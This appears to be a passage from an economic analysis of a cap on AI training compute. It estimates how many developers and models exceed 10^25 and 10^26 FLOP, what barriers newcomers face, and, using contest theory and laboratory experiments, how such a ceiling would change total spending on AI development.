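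For 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI projects more models than Kumar and Manning do, with about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. Both projections use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their rough agreement for the next year or so is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

Neither projection assumes a ceiling. In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment in the largest run grows about threefold a year until 2030. If K were fixed, a leader would have no use for that money in a single run, and smaller developers might or might not keep raising their budgets. Some of the models in these forecasts would then never be trained. However, counts of released models omit actors that could afford a run at the ceiling but choose not to do one today.

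### Developers and states

Counting models overstates the number of competitors, because the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the models.

| Developer | Models with at least 10²⁵ FLOP | Largest estimate on the list (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |
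| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (preliminary) |
| Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Inflection, Huawei and Aramco exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by at most 10 percent, so a small error in their compute figures could put them below it. When developers do not disclose enough, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some recent models from OpenAI and Google have no numerical estimate, so those two companies' largest runs were probably bigger than the table shows.

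On this list, only xAI's Grok-3 had clearly passed 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as a possible second. More developers have almost certainly passed it since. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the leading models would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026, which matches David Sacks's figure. The leading developers can easily afford this. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, enough to pay for about 60 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at March's rental price. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have therefore probably all passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and Meta may have.

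Epoch AI's list has an average of 2.75 models per developer. Dividing Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of model counts for the end of 2026 by that ratio gives roughly 28 developers above 10²⁵ FLOP and nine above 10²⁶. Both numbers are probably too high, because the ratio should rise as established developers keep releasing models.

AI revenue also falls sharply below the leading firms. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This gap would matter little at a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP but much more at 10²⁷, where the final training run costs a hundred times as much.

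Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company, is the only developer on the list with a clear link to a government's budget, and its Metabrain model barely qualifies. The list contains no model from a publicly funded research program, but this is weak evidence that no such program has reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI looked mainly at large companies, public benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded open models, so it could have missed a model that a government trained for its own agencies.

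In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg divided the compute in Epoch AI's database by country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of frontier models. Private companies own most of that compute. Yet a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs less than many governments spend on a single large research facility, so the price of compute alone does not explain why so few other countries appear in the data.

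### Barriers that money does not remove

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, whatever a Chinese buyer is willing to pay, but smuggling weakens the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An H100 with its share of the server and network costs between $24,000 and $48,000, according to Epoch AI. Even at the higher price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 67,000 H100s, enough for eight runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The real number may be lower, because smugglers surely charge more and trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

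Export controls that can slow a race to ever-larger clusters may do little to keep a rival from reaching a fixed ceiling. Each new generation of chips reduces the number needed for a training run at the ceiling, so a smaller shipment is enough. Huawei is also less exposed to the controls than developers that depend on Nvidia, because it designs its own AI chips.

Newcomers elsewhere can legally buy chips but may have to wait for them. According to Epoch AI, production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. More processor factories would not have helped. When supply is short, a manufacturer decides whose order to fill first, and a customer that buys every year has an advantage over a government or start-up that wants one large cluster.

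A newcomer needs few chips by current standards. Finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped chips for Google's TPU line with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so the run would need the equivalent of about 1.5 percent of one supplier's output for one quarter. The five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of the year Epoch AI examined. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies, some of which, like Google, also compete with the developers that would rent from them.

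Power is a barrier mainly at high ceilings. A data center of about one gigawatt takes roughly two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and in its 2025 projection power is the strongest constraint on training growth through 2030. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 100 days draws only about 20 megawatts for its chips, or perhaps 40 with the rest of the servers and cooling. A 10²⁷ run of the same length would need about 400 megawatts, which few newcomers could connect quickly. Spreading that run over a year would reduce the need to about 110 megawatts. As chips become more efficient, the same run needs a smaller connection, so this barrier falls if the ceiling stays fixed.

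Skilled staff are harder to obtain, because better hardware does not reduce the expertise a run requires. Pilz and colleagues caution that access to a large amount of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. Splitting a training run across thousands of chips easily creates bottlenecks that leave many of them idle. An inexperienced team that runs its chips at 20 percent of their rated speed pays twice as much for the same FLOP as a team that reaches 40 percent. Leading developers can afford large teams and attract top researchers, whose discoveries they keep secret.

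Some of that knowledge moves with people, such as the researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral. But Epoch AI doubts that copying favors followers much. It points out that researchers also move from poorer organizations to richer ones, and that large developers can copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai have large experiment budgets, which suggests that reading the leaders' papers and hiring their former employees has not spared them most of the work of finding out what succeeds. For a state without an established AI industry, experience with what works may be scarcer than money or chips.

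## Total spending when the contestants are fixed

A run at the ceiling costs pK, so a ceiling fixed in FLOP also caps spending on each run, and that cap falls as compute gets cheaper. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it would fall from about $160 million to $22 million in five years if compute per dollar grows by 49 percent a year.

Economists have studied spending caps since the 1990s, mostly in lobbying and sports. They did not consider training compute, so the claims here about a compute ceiling are derived from their results. This section holds the number of contestants, n, fixed to separate the effect of cheaper compute from the effect of newcomers. Other entry costs, F, can then be ignored, and total spending means spending on final training runs.

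### Cheaper compute without a ceiling

The first case is an all-pay auction with no ceiling, in which the developer with the largest training run wins. A run of x FLOP costs px dollars. If p halves, every developer gets twice as much compute per dollar. The developer that spends the most still wins, so no developer has a reason to change its budget. Total spending stays the same, and the runs become twice as large.

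*Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2006) proved a more general version for two contestants who value the prize at v₁ and v₂, with v₁ ≥ v₂. On average, the first spends v₂/2 and the second spends v₂²/(2v₁). This holds whenever both have the same cost function, larger bids cost more, and the cost has no sudden jumps. Neither expression includes the price of compute. If two developers each value the prize at $10 billion, they spend an average of $10 billion between them, whatever compute costs. That buys about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at $160 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at $22 million.

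This holds only if the price falls equally for both contestants. In the autumn of 2026, a 10²⁶ run cost about $190 million on rented H100s but only about $56 million for a company with its own modern data center. Che and Gale replied to Kaplan and Wettstein with a formula for contestants whose costs differ. Suppose an owner and a renter both value the prize at $10 billion, and the owner counts only what it paid for its chips. The formula gives expected total spending of about $2.9 billion. The renter stays out about 70 percent of the time, and the owner can usually win without spending much. If rental prices fell to the owner's cost, total spending would rise to $10 billion. So even without a ceiling or new entrants, cheaper compute can raise total spending if it mainly helps the developer with higher costs.

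### Equal contestants under a ceiling

Suppose that n developers each value the prize at V and that none may use more than K units of compute. If they all train at the ceiling, they tie, so each has a 1/n chance of the prize and an expected gain of V/n − pK. A developer that used slightly less compute would save a little money but be certain to lose, and nobody can use more. As long as pK is at most V/n, they all train at the ceiling and together spend npK.

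If pK is above V/n, they would lose money by all going to the ceiling. They randomize instead, as in the auction without a cap, and sometimes pick the ceiling itself. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all of them randomize in the same way and none can gain by changing its behavior alone, each breaks even on average. The reason is that the smallest outlays almost never win, so they cannot earn a profit, and a contestant only randomizes among outlays that do equally well. Someone always wins a prize worth V. If the contestants' combined profit is zero, they must spend V on average. Putting the two cases together gives

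expected total spending = min(V, npK),

the smaller of the prize and the cost of n runs at the ceiling. For ten developers and a prize of $10 billion, the threshold V/n is $1 billion:

| Cost of one run at the ceiling | Cost of ten such runs | Expected total spending | Expected profit per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
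| $160 million | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $840 million |
| $22 million | $220 million | $220 million | $978 million |

As the cost of a run falls from $160 million to $22 million, rent dissipation falls from 16 percent of the prize to 2.2 percent. The ten developers use 10²⁷ FLOP in total at both prices, so they keep all the savings. Without a ceiling, spending stays at $10 billion and all the savings go into more compute.

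The $10 billion figure is an illustration, but any prize above $1.6 billion gives the same total at today's price. The real prize is probably much larger, since Anthropic alone spends nearly $10 billion in a quarter.

The level of the ceiling matters more. At 10²⁷ FLOP a run costs $1.6 billion, above the $1 billion threshold, so ten developers would still be expected to spend the full $10 billion. The ceiling would start to reduce total spending only after the cost fell to the threshold, which would take 14 to 18 months with hardware progress of 37 to 49 percent a year.

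With three or more contestants and a cost per run above V/n, other equilibria exist in which some contestants stay out. At $1.6 billion per run, six of the ten developers could train at the ceiling and each expect a profit of about $67 million. A seventh would reduce everyone's chance to one in seven and expect to lose about $171 million, so the other four stay out. The six spend $9.6 billion, slightly less than the prize. Total spending in such equilibria can be as low as two thirds of V. They disappear once pK is below V/n, because a run at the ceiling is then profitable even if every other contestant does one too.

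### A stronger and a weaker contestant

When the contestants are equal, a ceiling never raises expected spending. Che and Gale's result that a ceiling can raise spending depends on contestants valuing the prize differently. A developer with many existing customers, for example, could earn more from having the best model than a newcomer could.

*Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) illustrates the result with a weaker contestant who values the prize at 2 and a stronger one who values it at 8, which can be read as billions of dollars. Without a cap, the weaker contestant never spends more than 2, so the stronger one doesn't need to either. The stronger one picks an amount between 0 and 2 at random and spends 1 on average. The weaker one spends nothing three quarters of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range, for an average of 0.25. Expected total spending is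 1.25.

A ceiling that costs between 1 and 2 does not change this total. With pK at 1.5, for example, the stronger contestant trains at the ceiling half the time and otherwise spends between 0 and 1, so it still spends 1 on average. The weaker one still stays out three quarters of the time. Once pK is below 1, both always train at the ceiling, spending 2pK in total. The total jumps from 1.25 to almost 2, then falls with pK. It returns to 1.25 when pK reaches 0.625, and below that the ceiling reduces spending.

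Nearly all of the jump in total spending comes from the weaker contestant. If it matches a rival at the ceiling, it wins half the time, which is worth 1. When reaching the ceiling costs 1.01, matching every time would lose money, so the weaker contestant mostly stays out. At 0.99, matching is profitable even against a rival certain to be at the ceiling. The weaker contestant's average spending therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.99, while the stronger one's hardly changes. Without a ceiling, the stronger contestant could respond by spending slightly more than its rival, and that threat keeps the weaker one out.

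This lowers the leader's chance of winning from 87.5 percent to 50 percent and its expected profit from 6 to about 3. Even if compute became free, its expected profit would be only 4.

Che and Gale suggest that a limit on individual research spending could raise total spending in the same way and bring an innovation sooner. But with hardware prices falling, the increase would not last. In their model, a cap raises expected spending only if it lies between v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(4v₁) and v₂/2. The upper end of this range is at most twice the lower end, so pK crosses the range before the price has halved. At 37 to 49 percent a year, halving takes about 21 to 26 months. In the example with values of 2 and 8, crossing the range takes 14 to 18 months.

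A third contestant can cause another jump. Suppose it values the prize at 1.5. It spends nothing without a ceiling, and it also stays out when the other two are at the ceiling and pK is above 0.5. Once pK drops below 0.5, a one-third chance of winning is worth more than the run costs, so the third contestant joins. Total spending then jumps from 1 to 1.5, which is again above the 1.25 spent without a ceiling, and falls back to 1.25 when pK is about 0.42. With many unequal contestants, total spending falls with the price but jumps each time a weaker contestant finds a run worthwhile.

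All of this assumes that contestants at the ceiling are equally likely to win. In *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, Szech (2015) dropped that assumption and found that the rule for ties can reverse the result. If the stronger contestant wins every tie, any cap below v₂ lowers expected spending. With values of 2 and 8 and pK at 1, Szech's formulas give a total of about 0.81, compared with 1.25 without a cap. With this cap, the weaker contestant stays out seven eighths of the time. If ties somewhat favor the weaker contestant, a well-chosen cap can raise the total to 3.2.

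If AI developers had equal compute, algorithms, data and staff would determine which of them built the best model. A follower with year-old methods gets much less out of the same compute than the leader. If the developer with the best model wins the whole prize, such a follower would lose at equal compute and have little reason to pay for a run at the ceiling. Total spending could then be close to the cost of one run rather than two. The jump in total spending is most likely when developers use similar methods, or when a slightly weaker model can still win many customers.

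### When a larger run only improves the odds

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) gives the standard solution of the lottery contest, in which each of n equal contestants spends (n − 1)V/n² competing for a prize worth V. With ten developers and a $10 billion prize, each developer spends $900 million, for a total of $9 billion.

A ceiling binds once pK is below that individual amount. At the ceiling, another dollar of compute would still add more than a dollar to a developer's expected winnings, so all ten go as far as they may. Their total is then

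min((n − 1)V/n, npK).

At $160 million per run, total spending is $1.6 billion, the same as in the all-pay auction. The kind of contest therefore does not affect total spending when the contestants are equal and the ceiling is low.

A ceiling matters more when the contestants are unequal. With prize values of 2 and 8 and no ceiling, the contestants in a lottery contest spend 0.32 and 1.28 in equilibrium. A ceiling between 0.5 and 1.28 restrains only the stronger contestant. The weaker one then spends more, because its dollars buy a larger share of the total, but its increase is always smaller than the stronger one's reduction. Below 0.5, both spend up to the ceiling.

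| Cost of a run at the ceiling | Total spending, all-pay auction | Total spending, lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The last column has no jump because the weaker contestant's chances improve gradually with every dollar it spends, so matching its rival never suddenly becomes worthwhile. *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) cites a proof by Fang that a cap does not raise total spending in lottery contests.

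### Larger fields and rising costs

The jump also disappears from all-pay auctions when the field is large enough. With two unequal contestants, the stronger one faces a rival that usually stays out, while the weaker one faces a rival that always spends. Olszewski and Siegel point out that in a large field, everyone faces almost the same rivals. A slightly lower cap then draws in only the few contestants who were close to joining, so total spending changes only slightly.

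In one of Olszewski and Siegel's examples, there are half as many identical prizes as contestants, and the contestants' values for a prize are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a cap, the half with the highest values spend 0.5 each, so the average is 0.25. With a cap of 0.25, everyone with a value above one third spends 0.25. The additional spenders raise the average by about 0.04, but the original ones spend half as much as before, which lowers it by 0.125, so the average falls to about 0.17. Olszewski and Siegel prove that when there are enough contestants, a binding cap always lowers total bids if each unit of effort costs no more than the last.

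Their proof does not show what would happen with about ten leading developers, which is more than two but not a large number. It also covers contests with many prizes, so it fits a market in which many developers earn something better than it fits a race for a single breakthrough.

A jump is also less likely when contestants know what the prize is worth to themselves but not to their rivals. *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* (Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela, 2002) shows that in this case, with constant or falling unit costs, a cap does not raise the average bid, however many contestants there are. The sharp jump in Che and Gale's example depends on each side knowing the other's value exactly. AI developers can only guess how much a rival values a lead, which would tend to spread the weaker side's response over a range of prices.

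The result changes if unit costs rise with the size of the training run. This may happen if a developer must pay more per chip to get a very large cluster at short notice, or must link several data centers to finish one run. Gavious and colleagues show that, with such costs, a cap can raise the average bid if there are enough bidders or if costs rise steeply enough. But a bid here means effort, which for a training run would be FLOP, and total FLOP can rise without total spending rising.

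In an example from Olszewski and Siegel, a cap raises total effort but lowers total cost. Each unit of effort costs 1 up to a level of 0.25 and 4 beyond it. Without a cap, the upper half of the field choose an effort of 0.3125, at a cost of 0.5 each. A cap of 0.25 rules out the expensive units and draws in more of the field. Average effort rises by about 7 percent, while average cost falls by a third. They prove that in large fields a binding cap lowers total cost whatever the shape of the cost function. A large field of developers under a compute ceiling could therefore use more compute in total and still spend less money on it.

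### Ceilings that developers can exceed at a price

The analysis so far has assumed that no contestant can exceed the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein objected that real caps are seldom so strict. American baseball and basketball teams, for instance, may exceed their leagues' salary caps if they pay a tax on the excess. A developer might exceed a training-compute ceiling and pay a fine, or hide part of a run at extra expense.

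If contestants can exceed the cap at an extra cost, and that cost is the same for both, Kaplan and Wettstein's theorem applies again. Expected spending, including fines and the cost of evasion, is the same as without a cap, and so are the chances of winning. The contestants buy less of what the cap restricts because some of the money goes to penalties. Two developers competing for a $10 billion prize would still spend $10 billion in total on average, but their training runs would be smaller.

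Che and Gale accepted this for contestants with equal costs. In their original model, the cap raised spending because it prevented the stronger side from outspending the weaker one, and a cap that the stronger side can exceed by accepting a penalty does not prevent this. However, they showed that total costs can still rise if the contestants' costs differ and the cap narrows the gap, which depends on the type of penalty. A contestant that raises money more cheaply can also pay fines more cheaply, so fines preserve its advantage and leave total costs unchanged. A prison sentence burdens both sides equally, which reduces the lower-cost side's advantage. The weaker side then competes harder, and expected total costs rise.

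In a third case, contestants can replace money with effort. If the stronger contestant relies more on money, a cap may bind only that contestant and push it into less efficient substitutes. This also makes the contest closer and raises total costs, including the cost of effort. A developer whose advantage is its large supply of chips could be in this position, with research playing the role of effort.

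How regulators enforce the ceiling matters because of this dispute. If they stop the run or bar the finished model from the market, the ceiling is close to Che and Gale's original cap. A ceiling enforced with fines in proportion to the excess compute is closer to a tax, and it becomes cheaper to exceed as p falls unless the fine is large compared with the price of compute. The dispute matters less in large fields, where Olszewski and Siegel find that caps of this kind always lower total bids, even if contestants' costs differ.

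### Laboratory tests

Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested Che and Gale's prediction with 240 participants at the University of Bonn, most of them undergraduates. Pairs competed in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 180 units of experimental money to one player and 60 to the other. Participants played 40 rounds against changing opponents and swapped roles halfway through. In one version the limit on bids was 200, too high to affect bidding in theory. In another it was 29, just under half the weaker player's value, the level at which the theory predicts the largest increase in spending.

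| Average bid | No effective cap: predicted | No effective cap: observed | Cap of 29: predicted | Cap of 29: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 30 | 33.3 | 29 | 25.2 |
| Weaker player | 10 | 12.4 | 29 | 20.2 |
| Total | 40 | 45.7 | 58 | 45.4 |

The cap encouraged the weaker players, but less than half as much as the theory predicted. They bid zero in 22 percent of rounds, although matching the cap would have earned them more. The stronger players reduced their bids more than predicted. As a result, total spending hardly changed, instead of rising by the predicted 45 percent.

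Total spending was 52.8 under a cap of 53, which should not have affected it, but this was not statistically different from either of the other totals. Each version had only six independent groups of players, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Also, under the cap of 29, both players are predicted to bid the maximum, so mistakes can only lower the total.

Rapoport and Amaldoss (2000), in *Mixed strategies and iterative elimination of strongly dominated strategies*, ran two experiments in which players could invest no more than their capital. Two players each chose an amount from a fixed set. Both lost what they invested, and the one who invested more received a fixed reward. Some pairs had equal capital and others did not. A tie counted as a loss for both, so players could not both settle on investing the limit, unlike in Che and Gale's model.

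For pairs with equal capital, Rapoport and Amaldoss compared behavior with an equilibrium in which both players randomize in the same way. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Lugovskyy (2003), in *Caps on Bidding in All-Pay Auctions*, found that the game has other equilibria and argued that these change the interpretation of the data. The reply, *In search of experimental support for an asymmetric equilibria solution* (2007), reports that the data are inconsistent with the alternative in which the two players behave differently, both on average and for individual players. This is weak evidence that people in identical positions do not easily divide into different roles. It gives some reason to prefer the symmetric solution for ten equal developers over solutions in which a few stay out, though a two-player game is a limited guide to a ten-player contest.

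The rule for ties in these experiments has a parallel in AI. Two developers with equally good models may undercut each other's prices until neither earns much. The formula min(V, npK) assumes that a tie leaves the prize intact and gives each side an equal chance of winning it. If a tie destroys most of the prize, a run at the ceiling is worth less, and total spending could be below npK.

Lim and colleagues varied the number of contestants in lottery contests without a cap. Groups of two, four or nine competed repeatedly for a prize of 1,000, and each player could spend up to 1,200 per round. In theory, players should spend less each as the group grows:

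| Players | Predicted spending per player | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 4 | 188 | 750 |
| 9 | 99 | 889 |

In the experiment, group size had little effect on average spending per player, so total spending rose with group size much faster than predicted. Groups of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize. Players in small groups tended to adjust their spending from one round to the next in ways that raised their profits, but in larger groups the adjustments were as likely to lower profits as to raise them.

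Most other laboratory studies of lottery contests also find more spending than theory predicts. According to Lim and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people spend less when their budgets are smaller than the prize. A ceiling might therefore reduce spending somewhat even if it is higher than the amount theory predicts each contestant would spend. AI developers have more experience and far more at stake than laboratory participants, and investors may stop them from losing money round after round. A group of nine developers therefore might not overspend by as much as laboratory participants do.

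A low ceiling limits such mistakes as well as deliberate spending. If each of the nine players could have spent at most 50, the group could have spent at most 450 per round, about half the predicted 889 and less than a sixth of what groups of nine actually spent. Likewise, ten developers that each complete one run at a $160 million ceiling can spend at most $1.6 billion on those runs, however badly they judge their chances. If developers without a ceiling overspend as the players did, a low ceiling would reduce spending on training runs by more than the theory predicts.

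## Total spending when new contestants can enter

When ten developers compete for a $10 billion prize and a training run at the compute ceiling costs $160 million, each can expect to earn $840 million before subtracting its other entry costs, F. Profits like that would attract newcomers. Under free entry, developers keep joining until one more would expect to lose money, so the number of contestants, n, depends on what it costs to compete. From here on, total spending includes F. I again derive the calculations for a compute ceiling from contest theory.

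### A prize of fixed size

Once F is included, each of n equal contestants at the ceiling expects a profit of

V/n − (pK + F).

Entry stops when one more contestant would make each contestant's expected profit negative, so n is the largest whole number that does not exceed V/(pK + F). Since n + 1 contestants would spend more than the prize, V, n contestants spend at least V − (pK + F). Total spending therefore differs from V by less than one contestant spends, however cheap chips become.

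Suppose V is $10 billion and F is $400 million. If a training run costs $160 million, entry costs $560 million and 17 developers enter, because an eighteenth would pay $560 million for a chance worth about $556 million. Together, the 17 spend $9.5 billion. When the cost of a run falls to $22 million, 23 developers enter and spend $9.7 billion. For run costs between these two, total spending stays between $9.4 billion and $10 billion, falling as chips get cheaper and rising each time another developer enters.

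Final runs, though, fall from 29 percent of spending at the higher price to 5 percent at the lower one. If the field had stayed at 17, total spending would have fallen to $7.2 billion. But six newcomers each pay for their own staff, data and experiments, which together cost slightly more than the savings on chips.

F would also limit the field to 25 contestants even if compute were free. If F were zero, 62 developers could train at the ceiling when a run costs $160 million, and 454 could when it costs $22 million. Their combined spending would be almost exactly $10 billion in both cases.

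For an entrant with MiniMax's proportions, part of F also falls with chip prices, and the cost of entry drops from about $970 million to $340 million in five years. The field would then grow from 10 to 29 entrants, and total spending would again hardly change, rising from $9.7 billion to $9.9 billion.

### The same contest without a ceiling

*Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) analyzes free entry into lottery contests with no cap. Potential contestants decide one after another whether to pay a non-refundable entry fee, and those who pay then compete. The paper counts the fees as part of total spending, which makes small fields look much less economical.

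In the simplest lottery contest, for example, four equal contestants together spend 75 percent of the prize trying to win it, which leaves each a profit of 6.25 percent of the prize before the entry fee. A fifth contestant would have reduced each contestant's profit to 4 percent. If no fifth contestant entered, the fee must be more than 4 percent of the prize, so the four fees add at least 16 percent and bring total spending to at least 91 percent.

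With a $10 billion prize and an entry cost of $400 million, the same reasoning gives five contestants. Each spends $1.6 billion on compute and just breaks even after paying F. Cheaper compute changes neither the number of contestants nor their budgets, only the size of their runs. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the price of compute starts to affect the size of the field:

| V = $10 billion, F = $400 million | No ceiling (lottery contest) | Run at ceiling costs $160 million | Run at ceiling costs $22 million |
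|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 5 | 17 | 23 |
| Spending on final runs | $8.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Other entry costs | $2.0 billion | $6.8 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Total spending | $10.0 billion | $9.5 billion | $9.7 billion |

If the prize is fixed and anyone can enter, a ceiling on training compute hardly reduces total spending. It replaces a few very large training runs with many smaller ones, each with its own research program.

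In an all-pay auction, the comparison depends on whether developers can see who has already entered. Hillman and Samet considered contestants who simultaneously choose how much to spend and must spend some minimum to take part. As the number of potential contestants grows, expected total spending approaches the prize minus one contestant's minimum. With a $560 million minimum, that is $9.4 billion, about the same as under the ceiling.

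The result is very different if developers enter one after another. Equal rivals in an uncapped all-pay auction expect no profit from the contest itself. A second developer therefore could not recover its entry cost, F, and would stay out, so the first could take the prize for little more than F. A ceiling removes this deterrent because the first developer can no longer outspend the second. Total spending could then rise from about $400 million to $9.5 billion. This is an extreme case that does not closely resemble an industry with several leading developers.

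Cornes and Hartley's one-at-a-time process also prevents too many contestants from entering by accident. They point out that contestants deciding simultaneously would have trouble coordinating. Suppose 40 developers could each afford a run at $160 million and none knew what the others would do. In the symmetric equilibrium, each enters with a probability of about 45 percent, and total spending averages $10 billion. But the number of entrants varies by chance. About three quarters of the time, between 15 and 21 developers enter and spend a total of $8.4 billion to $11.8 billion. When more than 17 enter, their combined spending exceeds their combined expected winnings.

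Risk aversion, by contrast, lowers total spending. A developer in a field of 17 has about a 6 percent chance of winning, so it will probably lose its $560 million. Hillman and Samet show that contestants who dislike risk spend less than the prize in total, however many of them there are. A start-up that could not survive the loss would want its expected winnings to exceed its spending, while an investor with stakes in several developers might accept expected winnings that only equal the spending.

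### A leader with better methods

So far, all contestants have been equally efficient. Cornes and Hartley also examined contests in which some contestants get more out of each dollar than others. If there are enough potential contestants of the most efficient type and entry fees are low, only that type enters, and total spending again approaches the value of the prize.

A single superior contestant lowers total spending. Suppose one contestant's dollars count twice as much as everyone else's, and there are no entry fees and no ceiling. As the field grows, total spending approaches only 75 percent of the prize, and the superior contestant keeps the other 25 percent as profit. If its dollars count ten times as much, total spending approaches 19 percent.

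A leader with better algorithms could be in that position. In the next table, the leader's compute counts double under the lottery rule, V and F are unchanged, and ordinary followers enter until the next one would lose money.

| | Followers | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 2 | 60% | $3.2 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Run at ceiling costs $160 million | 15 | 12% | $0.6 billion | $9.0 billion |
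| Run at ceiling costs $22 million | 21 | 9% | $0.4 billion | $9.3 billion |

Without a ceiling, the leader spends $2.4 billion on compute, which makes the contest too expensive for a third follower. Under the ceiling, the leader can spend only $160 million, so 13 more followers enter. The ceiling therefore raises total spending by about a third.

With only two unequal contestants, as in Che and Gale's model, a ceiling could also raise total spending, but the increase disappeared once the training run became cheap enough. With free entry and a fixed prize, the increase lasts because spending by new followers replaces whatever the existing ones save. This result depends on the lottery rule, since followers with worse methods would stay out if the best model were certain to win the whole prize.

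### A prize that shrinks as rivals enter

A larger field may also reduce the prize, because customers can play developers with equally good models off against each other.

Economists often describe such a market with Cournot's model, in which firms sell identical products and each decides how much to sell. With a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs, each of n firms earns

A/(n + 1)²,

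where A measures the size of the market. If A is $40 billion, a single firm earns $10 billion, the same as the fixed prize above. Two firms earn $8.9 billion between them, and seven earn $4.4 billion. Part of the missing profit goes to customers as lower prices.

A developer now enters only if its earnings, A/(n + 1)², at least cover the cost of entry, pK + F. When entry costs $560 million, seven developers enter and earn $625 million each. An eighth would reduce each developer's earnings to $494 million, which is below the cost of entry. If that cost falls to $422 million, the eighth developer can enter, but a ninth cannot.

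| Prize | F | Contestants, run at $160 million | Contestants, run at $22 million | Total spending, run at $160 million | Total spending, run at $22 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $10 billion | $400 million | 17 | 23 | $9.5 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Fixed at $10 billion | 0 | 62 | 454 | $9.9 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Shrinking, A = $40 billion | $400 million | 7 | 8 | $3.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
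| Shrinking, A = $40 billion | 0 | 14 | 41 | $2.2 billion | $0.9 billion |

With a fixed prize, halving the cost of entry doubles the number of contestants. In Cournot's model, halving the cost raises n + 1, where n is the number of firms, by only about 41 percent, because each new firm takes customers from the others and also pushes prices down. Total spending in this model falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the entry cost, so cheaper chips reduce spending even though more firms enter.

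Competition could be milder or much harsher than this. Developers whose models suit different customers would lose less profit to a newcomer. If their models were interchangeable and they competed only on price, a second developer might be unable to recover its entry cost. Total spending could then be as low as one developer's budget.

### Which prize AI developers compete for

The shrinking prize better describes ordinary profit from selling models. Even Cournot's model probably overstates how many newcomers this prize would attract, because it gives every firm an equal share, while AI revenue today is divided very unequally. A newcomer that expects a tenth of the leader's sales needs a much larger market, or a much cheaper training run, to profit from entering.

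The fixed prize fits a race for a decisive lead, in which the first developer to reach some capability gains an advantage that the others cannot compete away. Another contestant lowers everyone else's chance of winning but does not change what the winner gets. A ceiling might make this prize smaller from the start, because the winner could not extend its lead with a larger run. But as long as the prize is worth the same to whoever wins it, free entry keeps total spending close to V.

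For a state, independence from foreign suppliers may be worth an amount D, even if its own model is never the best. The state enters if

V/n + D ≥ pK + F,

which allows it to expect a loss on the contest itself of up to D. If D is $500 million and entry costs $560 million, the state's chance at the prize has to be worth only $60 million, so it would join even in a field of 166. Once entry costs less than $500 million, it joins however many others there are. With F at $400 million, that happens when the run costs less than $100 million, about 14 to 18 months from now if hardware progress continues at 37 to 49 percent a year.

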